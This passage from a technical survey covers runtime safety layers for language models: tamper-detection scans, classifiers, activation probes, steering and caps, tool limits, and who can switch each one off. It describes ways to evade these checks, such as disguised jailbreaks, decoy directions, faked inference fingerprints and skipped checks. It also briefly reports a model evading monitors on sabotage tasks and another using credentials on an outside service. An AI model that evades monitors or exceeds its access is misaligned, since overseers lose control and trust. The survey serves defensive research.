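A developer could release or serve a hardened copy of a model and keep an editable one for research. The developer would have to test both, and a thief might take the editable copy. Keeping several variants is already normal practice. For its introspection study, Anthropic used unreleased "helpful-only" versions of its models, which had the same initial training as the public models but were then trained further to avoid refusals.

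Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Palette*, built variants that refuse less for authorised professionals, such as vaccine researchers. The provider checks a user's credentials and loads an adapter for the permitted subject. Users get only the model's answers, and the adapters stay on the provider's servers. Training teaches each adapter to turn an activation h into

h − yλr

where r is the refusal direction, λ sets the strength, and y is 1 for permitted requests and 0 for all others. With h = (3, 4), r = (1, 0) and λ = 2, a permitted request moves to (1, 4), while any other request should stay at (3, 4).

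In practice, the boundary was less clean. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused requests on each subject, in percent.

| Authorised subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Chemistry | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Biology | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 85.2 |

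With the chemistry adapter, the model also answered about a quarter of the biology questions. A conditional steering method that Tan and colleagues used for comparison did worse, reducing biology refusals to 46.1%. An authorised edit can therefore go beyond what the provider intended, even when the credential check works.

**A prompt.** One sentence added to the prompt can make Llama 3.3 70B restart more often under steering. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a prompt could also suppress restarts when steering is desirable, but they tested only prompts meant to increase resistance. A developer could use a suppressing prompt to keep restarts from interfering with a test. As a security measure, this is the weakest of the four designs, because a deployer with ordinary interface access can usually write the system prompt. Adding a password would make it another secret signal, which anyone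 who saw the prompt could copy.

### Checking that a model is unaltered

An operator can check whether someone has altered a model's weights, even though they may be unable to make the model reject unauthorised edits. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the serving software checks a checkpoint's hash, signature and recorded safety configuration, and loads the model only if all three pass. These checks catch only changes made after signing. The hash check also fails after legitimate changes, such as quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

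Scanners check the model itself for signs of tampering. Tanveer tested one on 22 models, five of which contained backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so an operator who rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all the clean ones.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presented a faster scan that takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. It runs pairs of prompts that differ mainly in harmfulness, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It then measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie:

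separation = (average harmful position − average harmless position) / typical spread

If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. A model passes this test if its separation is above 3.5 and gets the most serious warning if it is below 2. An optional second test compares the direction between the two groups with a stored baseline from the original model. To pass, the cosine similarity must be above 0.8 and the separation must have changed by less than 20%.

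| Model | Separation | Similarity to the original's direction | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | – | 57 |
| The same model, refusals ablated | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.66 | – | 5 |
| The same model, refusals removed | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100 |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Largely unchanged | 97 |

The ablated Llama fails both tests. DarkIdol answers almost every harmful request but passes both, because its fine-tuning changed its behaviour without noticeably changing the activations that the scan measures. Messenger looked for a drop in separation across most of DarkIdol's layers and found none. The scan can't detect this kind of change, so Messenger recommends testing a model's answers as well.

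Detection of the altered Gemma is less certain than the paper suggests. Messenger counts the model as caught by the second test because its similarity to the original fell to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer the scan would normally select, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, so the model would have narrowly passed.

Across 14 models, the separation test was right 71% of the time when Messenger set the test's thresholds without using the model being tested. One apparent error was the official Mistral 7B Instruct, which got the most serious warning and answered 95% of harmful requests. The warning correctly marked the model as unsafe, but it would have misled someone looking for tampering. Of the 42 measurements, 26 had a margin of error that crossed the pass mark.

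Defences such as Decoy Direction Optimization could distort the results of a scan like this, because they add a large difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A model hardened this way would probably need its own baseline. Someone who had removed a model's refusals might also add a decoy to pass the separation test.

Customers of a cloud host cannot scan the weights, so they need to check the running model from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes asking a model an everyday question many times and comparing the distribution of its one-token answers with that expected from the advertised model. The method is meant to catch hosts that substitute a cheaper model. It could easily miss a steering vector that the host applies only to certain requests.

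*DiFR* (2025) describes a closer check, in which the host sends a compressed "fingerprint" of the activations along with the text. The customer, or someone acting for them, runs the model the host claims to use on the same text and compares the fingerprints. In a toy version that projects each activation onto (0.6, 0.8), the original activation (3, 4) gives 5 and the steered activation (3, 6) gives 6.6, so the comparison would reveal the edit.

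A dishonest host can get around this check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a host could produce any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. For example, it could generate an answer with steering, run the unedited model over that answer and send the resulting fingerprints. The check would then prove only that the claimed model can process the text, not that it generated it. The verifier therefore also has to check how the host chose each token.

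Rerunning a large model also requires hardware that most customers lack. In the *TensorCommitments* scheme (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the host instead produces a cryptographic tag tied to the computation, which the customer can check without rerunning the model. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the host's computing time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of that time.

All these checks on a running model need an agreed reference. If a developer's steering rule is supposed to be active, the reference has to include it, or the check may flag the authorised edit as tampering.

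## Runtime safety layers and who can remove them

Runtime safety layers use different information, so an attack that gets past one may not get past another. Text classifiers use the conversation, probes and caps use the activations, and tool limits need neither. The layers also differ in who can switch them off.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and scores it for harm. It can block a prompt or stop an answer partway through. It doesn't need the main model's activations, so an operator can use it with any model, including one that another company hosts. But it works only if the harm is apparent from the text, and attackers can disguise it.

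Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that version. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the prompt. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

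To catch such attacks, Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. They had human testers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the new system's rate was about half the old one's. However, the new system needed 50% more compute.

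A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and an expensive one only on the suspicious ones. The average cost is

cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the average cost is 1 + 0.1·3 = 1.3, compared with 3 for running the second classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of the total because it reads every exchange.

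A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the operator can set a low threshold. A miss is more serious because the second classifier never reads that exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that this might allow new attacks, since an attacker would only have to fool the weaker model.

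### A probe as the first stage

Anthropic later replaced the lightweight text classifier with a linear probe. The probe adds very little work because it reads activations that the main model computes anyway. A probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

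The probe scores every token, and one stray high score could interrupt a harmless answer. The system therefore uses a running average of the scores:

s̄ₜ = a·sₜ + (1 − a)·s̄ₜ₋₁

Suppose a = ½ and the alarm threshold is 2.5. Scores of 0, 4, 0 and 0 give averages of 0, 2, 1 and 0.5, so the alarm doesn't go off. Scores of 0, 4, 4 and 4 give averages of 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, which triggers the alarm at the third token.

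Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, even if the harm appears only near the end. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score a harmless opening as harmless with little penalty, even if the exchange later turned harmful.

When the averaged score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

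final = 0.55·probe + 0.45·classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

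The headline figures in the ICLR abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* are for the cascade without probes, while those in the full paper's abstract are for the version with a probe, so the two sets of results are easy to confuse.

| | Without probes | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic passed to the second stage | About 10% | About 5.5% |
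| Red-teaming | 569,000 queries | 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 | 1 |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.036% | 0.05% |
| Cost compared with the exchange classifier | 5.4 times lower | About 40 times lower |

The cost saving is much clearer than any gain in robustness. At the rate found for the cascade without probes, testers would have expected 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about half the time by chance. The systems also protected different models. Staging accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving, because the updated second-stage classifier alone cut costs threefold.

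In the main red-teaming programme, no tester found one attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. But expert testers outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a subject.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic in which the system scored exchanges in the background. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate should be lower.

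### Gemini and very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They run only on the prompt, which for Gemini can be up to a million tokens long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

Averaging is one reason a probe can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 5, while all the others score −1. The average is about −0.99, well below an alarm threshold of zero. If the probe instead averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result, the score is 5.

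In the tests, a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%. Combining attention with short windows reduced the miss rate to 3% without training on long prompts, but false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same text. Their error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

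They also built a cascade that treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as harmful if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash otherwise. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large enough that Flash alone could have the lower true error.

Attackers who adapt remain a problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak methods, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But when another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has still used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini services, where even an imperfect probe can stop careless attackers using little compute.

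### Reflection AI's cyber probe

Coding agents are harder to monitor because a single session can contain many harmless steps and one harmful one. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection AI described a probe for this setting, built for its model Beam (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and a small memory that it updates at each token, so its score also reflects earlier messages.

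The probe's training sessions were divided into more than a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. If each session had only one label, the probe could learn to flag a refusal just because it followed a harmful request. Labelling each chunk trains the probe to lower its score when the model refuses and raise it again if the model later starts to help.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, while a text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, where a trace is the record of one session. The probe flagged 5.44% of new benign traces, which were deliberately challenging. That rate would make a general service very annoying to use, but on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) and Kimi K3 flagged one.

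The comparison gives the probe an advantage because the probe specialised in cyber misuse and its training labels came from a more elaborate process that used several calls per chunk. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that received a written policy and judged each chunk in a single call. A text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe might close much of the gap. On isolated requests from another benchmark, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe raised about twice as many false alarms (5.7% compared with 2.9%).

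To test the probe against jailbreaks, the researchers replayed attacks that an automated system from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked. The probe still missed successful attacks across a wide range of harms, with at least one for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The attacking system also had no feedback from the probe. Given the Gemini results, an attacker who could test prompts against the probe would probably do better.

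Running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, separate from the four that ran the model, reduced Beam's total output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Because of the extra processor, output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing seems better for most operators.

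### What happens after an alarm

A probe only produces a score, and the surrounding software must act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one approach, which the company uses for sensitive subjects on its two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. When a classifier that reads activations indicates that harmful text may be coming, the system stops sending the answer to the user. A separate check then examines the content, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes sending it, so a false alarm usually only delays the answer.

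OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A text classifier is easier to reuse, which helps a company that releases models every few months.

On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's full monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers had information that real attackers would lack, including live classifier results and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

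The operator also has to decide what happens if a probe is too slow or crashes. *Undercurrent*, an open-source library for running probes on live models (Khatri, 2026), has a setting that determines whether generation continues or stops. Continuing makes sense for a probe that tracks quality, while stopping is safer for one that guards against serious misuse. A person who can edit this setting can weaken a safeguard without removing it, by letting generation continue when the probe doesn't return a result in time.

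When a probe raises an alarm, vLLM usually generates at least one more token before the request stops, because it processes requests in batches. Waiting for a slow probe holds up every request in the batch. Operators can avoid the delay by running the probe in the background, but an overloaded background probe skips some activations by default.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

A cap changes a model's activations so that the model gives a different answer, rather than blocking the answer. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis keeps a model close to its normal assistant character and requires write access to several layers.

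Lu and colleagues found the axis in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and report capping results for Qwen and Llama. They used 1,100 jailbreak attempts covering 44 kinds of harm. In each attempt, they told the model to play a character likely to help, such as an extremist, and then asked a harmful question. Without capping, these attempts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. When asked the same kinds of question without a character, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5–4.5% of the time.

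Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its own summary of the research. If a 60% reduction applied across the whole range of starting rates, 26–35% of attempts would still succeed, so a cap is not enough by itself. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these attempts, so the reduction on new attempts might be smaller.

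The capability tests, on which capping caused no loss, included one of emotional intelligence, because the researchers suspected that capping might weaken such skills.

Capping may be more useful in long conversations where nobody is attacking the model. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually began acting as a romantic companion, then responded enthusiastically when the user hinted at self-harm. It did not do this with capping on. A text classifier might have caught the last message, but a cap can act before any single message is clearly harmful.

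A cap on this axis offers little protection when a model gives dangerous help in its ordinary character, for example by answering a polite question from a biology student with bad intentions. Distance from the assistant character is also only a rough guide to danger. Qwen moved about as far along the axis when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

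### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering uses a reading of the activations to control an edit:

h → h + g(h)·αv

The gate g(h) determines how much of the steering vector to add. In Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), a 2025 method that *GAPS* (2026) summarises, the gate is either 0 or 1, depending on how closely the activation aligns with a chosen condition direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scales the edit continuously, so that the steering is strong only when unwanted content appears. The paper reports that this method reduces toxic text more than CAST does and harms performance less.

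For h = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, a gate value of 0.9 moves the activation to (3, 5.8), while a value of 0.1 moves it to (3, 4.2). An on-off gate would either move it to (3, 6) or leave it at (3, 4).

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a more cautious design for a small model. A classifier checks whether the prompt concerns shutdown, and the system applies steering only if it does. The system tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough while meeting a condition on the model's output probabilities.

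Conditional steering limits the kind of accidental damage that Xiong and colleagues found when they applied a formatting vector to every conversation. But it fails if either the probe or the steering fails. If a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and steering makes the answer safe in 80% of those cases, the system handles 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful requests. Blocking every flagged answer would handle 90% but would interrupt more harmless users. Steering therefore suits mild or uncertain problems, where a slightly altered answer does less harm than a refusal.

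### Limits on tools and permissions

A model acts on the world through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The software that runs these tools can restrict which commands the model may use, which files and websites it can reach, and which passwords it receives. A sandbox with no network connection stops an agent from contacting an outside server, whether the agent has been misled, is being misused or has made a mistake. These limits do not depend on the activations, so they work the same way whether or not anyone has edited the model. They can fail if they are configured incorrectly or if the agent can break out of the sandbox.

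The system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test by the AI Security Institute in which Sol received an impossible task. Sol ran code on an external service using credentials it had access to, which set off a security alert. The credentials were not sensitive, but blocking connections to outside services would have prevented the action.

Some apparent limits still depend on the model's compliance. Developers who use OpenAI's models can write rules about which actions need a user's confirmation, and OpenAI trains the models to follow them. Such a rule is a weaker limit than withholding a password, because the model could ignore it. For actions with serious consequences, developers should enforce the confirmation in the tool's software.

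According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of similar models inside the company. Isolation has the advantage of not depending on anyone recognising bad intentions.

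Restricting an agent's permissions does not stop it from writing harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon, which a user can request through chat alone. Strict limits also obstruct legitimate work, since a security engineer may need an agent to scan networks or test an exploit. To address this, OpenAI runs programmes that give verified users more freedom in cybersecurity and biology. It still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

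Providers can also act on accounts. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to link exploits together, and can restrict or ban the user. This can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests. The provider must be able to tie requests to an account and keep records of them.

### Who can switch off each layer

The table compares the layers by who can remove them. "Anyone with the weights" includes open-weight users, deployers who run the model on their own servers, cloud hosts and thieves, all assumed to have the hardware to run it.

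| Layer | Provider's staff who run the service | Customer of a hosted model | Intruder in the serving software | Anyone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Yes, by editing or retraining | No, though fine-tuning may weaken them if the provider offers it | Only with write access to the model | Yes, by editing or retraining |
| Text classifier | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | If the same software runs or calls it | Yes |
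| Probe | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | Usually | Yes |
| Cap or steering rule | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | Usually | Yes |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Yes, for tools the provider runs | Only for tools the customer runs | If the same software enforces them | Yes, on their own machines |
| Account monitoring and bans | Yes | No | Only with access to account systems | Yes, by running the model without accounts |

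An intruder is more likely to reach a probe than a separate text classifier, because the probe has to get its activations from the software that runs the model. An operator can gain some protection by running the text classifier on other machines and having those machines withhold any answer that lacks a valid score. If the serving software instead requests the score and determines whether to release the answer, an intruder who controls that software can skip the check.

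People who run an open-weight model can remove every safety layer outside the weights, including any sandbox on their own computers, but this doesn't give the model access to other people's computers. A bank's login page works the same way no matter who runs the agent trying to log in. For open models, the target's own permissions are often the only controls an attacker can't simply turn off.

Customers of a hosted model cannot remove any of the provider's safety layers unless the provider allows it, and they can't tell which layers are running. A company that moves from a closed model to an open one on a cloud host may lose classifiers and probes without noticing, because ordinary requests will get much the same answers. Before it moves, it should ask the host which layers it runs, and add its own text classifier if the host runs none.

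## Keeping layers effective when the model offsets an edit

An operator who runs several safety layers together may get less protection than their separate test results suggest. Steering changes the activations that a probe reads, and the model's own layers then offset part of the steering. A probe that worked well on the unsteered model may then receive activations unlike those in its training data.

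This can cause at least three problems. Researchers have measured parts of each, but not when a model with safety steering switched on receives a harmful request, which is the case that matters most here.

| Problem | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Steering delivers less than its setting suggests | Many models offset part of an edit | They also offset safety steering, by an unknown amount |
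| A restart undoes steering that worked at first | Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returns to its original topic in mid-answer | A model could return to a harmful answer in the same way |
| A probe misreads steered activations | Steered activations differ detectably from normal ones | A misuse probe misses more attacks when steering is on |

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in which steering a single layer did not change the model's behaviour at all. Probes detected the edit at that layer, but its effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output. An operator who checked only a probe close to the edit would have concluded that the single-layer steering worked.

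If the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues recorded also happened under safety steering, a model might begin to refuse, stop, and then answer the harmful request.

The evidence that probes misread steered activations is indirect, and nobody appears to have published a test of a misuse probe on a steered model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that linear probes could distinguish steered from unsteered activations in Llama 3.1 8B, and did so more accurately as the steering got stronger. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which truthfulness probes did not generalise even to negated statements.

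### A worked example of joint failure

Suppose 100 harmful attempts on a model would succeed without runtime controls. Steering would stop 50 of them, but the model offsets the edit in 20 of those cases, so 70 still succeed. A probe then checks the answers. It caught 90% of harmful answers in tests on the unsteered model, and if it does as well on the steered model, 7 attempts get through.

The 20 restored answers may be harder to catch because their activations contain both the edit and the model's reaction to it. If the probe catches only 60% of them, it misses 8. It also misses 5 of the other 50, so 13 get through.

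| Assumptions | Calculation | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 5 |
| Compensation, but the probe works as before | 100 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 7 |
| Compensation, and the probe is worse on restored answers | 50 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 | 13 |

These numbers are invented, but the error they illustrate is a common one. The chance that both controls fail is

P(both fail) = P(steering fails) × P(probe misses, given that steering failed)

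Among the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the result is 0.7 × 13/70 = 0.13. Multiplying the separate test results gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is too low because it uses 0.1 instead of 13/70 (about 0.19). An operator can find the correct figure only by attacking the model with both controls on.

The operator should also run the same attacks with each control switched off in turn, to see what each contributes. The test has to be fairly large, because if 13 in 1,000 attempts get through, 100 attempts will show no failures about 27% of the time. Testing only attacks that succeed against the unprotected model is more efficient, but it would miss any that succeed only because of the steering. If steering weakened refusals in just 1% of the other 900 attempts, nine more harmful answers would reach the probe.

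### Judging steering by behaviour

A deployer usually has to choose a steering strength once and then use it on prompts nobody anticipated. Ding and colleagues built FaithSteer-BENCH to test steering under this condition. They choose each method's strength on separate calibration data and keep it fixed for all later tests. The questions are multiple choice and cover eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy. A method has to pass three gates:

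| Gate | What it tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary questions about the target behaviour | Average probability of the desired answer at least 0.70 and up by at least 0.15, accuracy up by at least 0.05, and variance at most 0.02 |
| Utility | Four general tests, including MMLU | Accuracy falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | The same questions with altered prompts | At least 80% of the desired answer's probability remains under the worst alteration |

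The alterations include giving the model a role, relabelling the options and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

Ding and colleagues report refusal results for two methods, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All eight combinations failed the control gate. Only the four CAA combinations passed the utility gate, and only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

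The control failures partly reflect strict pass marks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA raised the average probability of the desired answer from 0.65 to 0.77, which is useful but short of the required increase. The robustness test measures how much of its original score a model keeps, so a model with little control to lose can pass. In the only pass, Gemma kept 83% of its score under Base64, but the score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, below the 0.50 expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

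Base64 pushed nearly every score in this comparison to about 0.5. A model that couldn't decode the question would score the same, so these results don't show whether steering failed or the model couldn't read the prompt. The benchmark also uses older models, and it scores only which option the model chooses, so it cannot detect a restart halfway through an answer.

One case study gives a better reason to measure behaviour. With ITI on Llama 2 13B Chat, Base64 increased the average size of the change in activations from 54.7 to 62.4, and the consistency score for the direction of the changes rose from 0.60 to 0.91. Yet the probability of the desired answer fell from 0.75 to 0.49. Someone who monitored only the activations would have thought the steering had become stronger.

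Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to where to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared each layer's probe accuracy with the benefit of steering there in speech recognition models. In one test on OpenAI's Whisper, the two had almost no correlation (0.004). The probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. In one test on HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent. A probe can therefore suggest layers to try, but the operator still has to compare the results of steering at each one.

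### Testing many strengths and whole conversations

Testing a steering edit at only one strength can miss how close a model is to failure. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small open models, using 150 target concepts and 50 prompts. A language model judged whether each answer lacked the concept, expressed it coherently or no longer answered the prompt properly.

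As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase turned answers that lacked the concept into incoherent ones. Averaged over all strengths, 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. The concepts ranged from using emojis to adopting a persona, so these figures do not predict success rates for safety steering. Because the effective range varies so much, a developer should test a range of strengths for each vector instead of copying a strength from another.

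Such a chart also helps in choosing the strength of an edit. When several strengths did about equally well, Ding and colleagues preferred one in a stable part of the curve to one at an isolated peak. This is sensible if compensation varies from prompt to prompt, because the edit's strength in the later layers will vary too.

Tests also need to cover whole conversations. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive towards distressed users. They then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. One method added a fixed vector, and two others changed an activation only when it fell below a threshold.

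The settings came from tests on single answers, which had to keep at least 90% of the coherence of a normal, well-behaved model. All three methods restored compassion throughout ten-turn conversations, but these longer tests also revealed problems with fixed steering that single answers would not have shown. Coherence declined from turn to turn, and the model repeated itself more than under either conditional method.

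### Probes on a steered model

For a linear probe that reads an activation immediately after an edit, the effect of steering is simple to calculate:

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

Adding αv to an activation h shifts a probe's score, w·h + b, by α(w·v). For example, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 raises an alarm when its score is above zero. For h = (3, 4) the score is 1, so the probe raises an alarm. Adding v = (−0.6, 0.8) with α = 2 lowers the score by 1.2 to −0.2, so the probe no longer raises an alarm, even though the request is just as harmful as before.

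Lowering the threshold by 1.2 would solve the problem in this case. It would not be enough with conditional steering, where the shift differs between tokens, or for a probe at a later layer, where the layers in between have transformed the edit and offset part of it. The developer should instead record activations with steering on, retrain the probe on them and set its threshold using new examples. The developer must repeat these steps after any change to the vector, its strength or its position.

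The reasons to retrain are the arithmetic and similar failures elsewhere. For example, the Gemini probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones. The size of the benefit from retraining is unknown for a steered model.

An option that takes less work is to put the probe before the edit. Steering at layer 20 leaves the activations at layers 1 to 19 as they would normally be for the same text. The steered model may write different text, but the probe will still read the normal activations for that text. However, earlier layers may give a weaker signal.

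When a probe and an edit use the same point in the model, the serving software determines which runs first. In Blum and colleagues' OrigaMI system, this depends on the order in which the operator lists the programs. Swapping the two entries could therefore shift every probe score, even if the probe and the steering vector stay the same.

Steering and monitoring should also not rely on the same direction at the same point. Suppose the operator caps activations along w at a maximum of 2, and a probe reads the activations after the cap. The probe's score, w·h − 2, can never exceed zero, so the probe will never raise an alarm, however harmful the request. It therefore can't show whether the cap made the answer safe or the model produced the harmful answer by another route.

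### Adjusting the strength by feedback

If a model offsets part of an edit, the operator could measure how much remains and make a larger edit. Suppose an activation's position along a safety direction is 3, the target is 5, and later layers offset 40% of any edit. Adding 2 then moves the final position only to 4.2.

A push equal to the remaining gap doesn't close the gap, because the push shrinks as the gap does. The position settles at 3.75, where the push is 1.25 and only 0.75 of it gets through. If the controller also adds up past gaps, the push keeps growing until it reaches about 3.33, of which 2 gets through, and the position reaches the target of 5. The accumulated total can carry the position past the target, so engineers often add a term that responds to how fast the gap is changing.

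Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea from one model layer to the next. In their tests, steering in proportion to the gap left a lasting error. Adding a term for past gaps removed that error but caused overshoot, which the third term reduced. With all three terms, the share of toxic continuations from Llama 3 8B fell from 5.8% to 0.7%. A similar method without the second and third terms reached 1.2%. The difference between the two methods is about as large as the reported margins of error.

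Despite the title, this method does not react to the answer in progress. It computes its vectors in advance from average activations. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, therefore call it effectively open-loop, meaning that it has no live feedback. Their own method sets the edit at each layer to

(β* − v·h)·Kv

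where β* is the target position along the direction v. The matrix K, which they compute in advance, allows for how later layers will transform the edit. If K changes nothing, v = (1, 0) and β* = 5, then h = (3, 4) moves up to (5, 4) and h = (6, 4) moves down to (5, 4).

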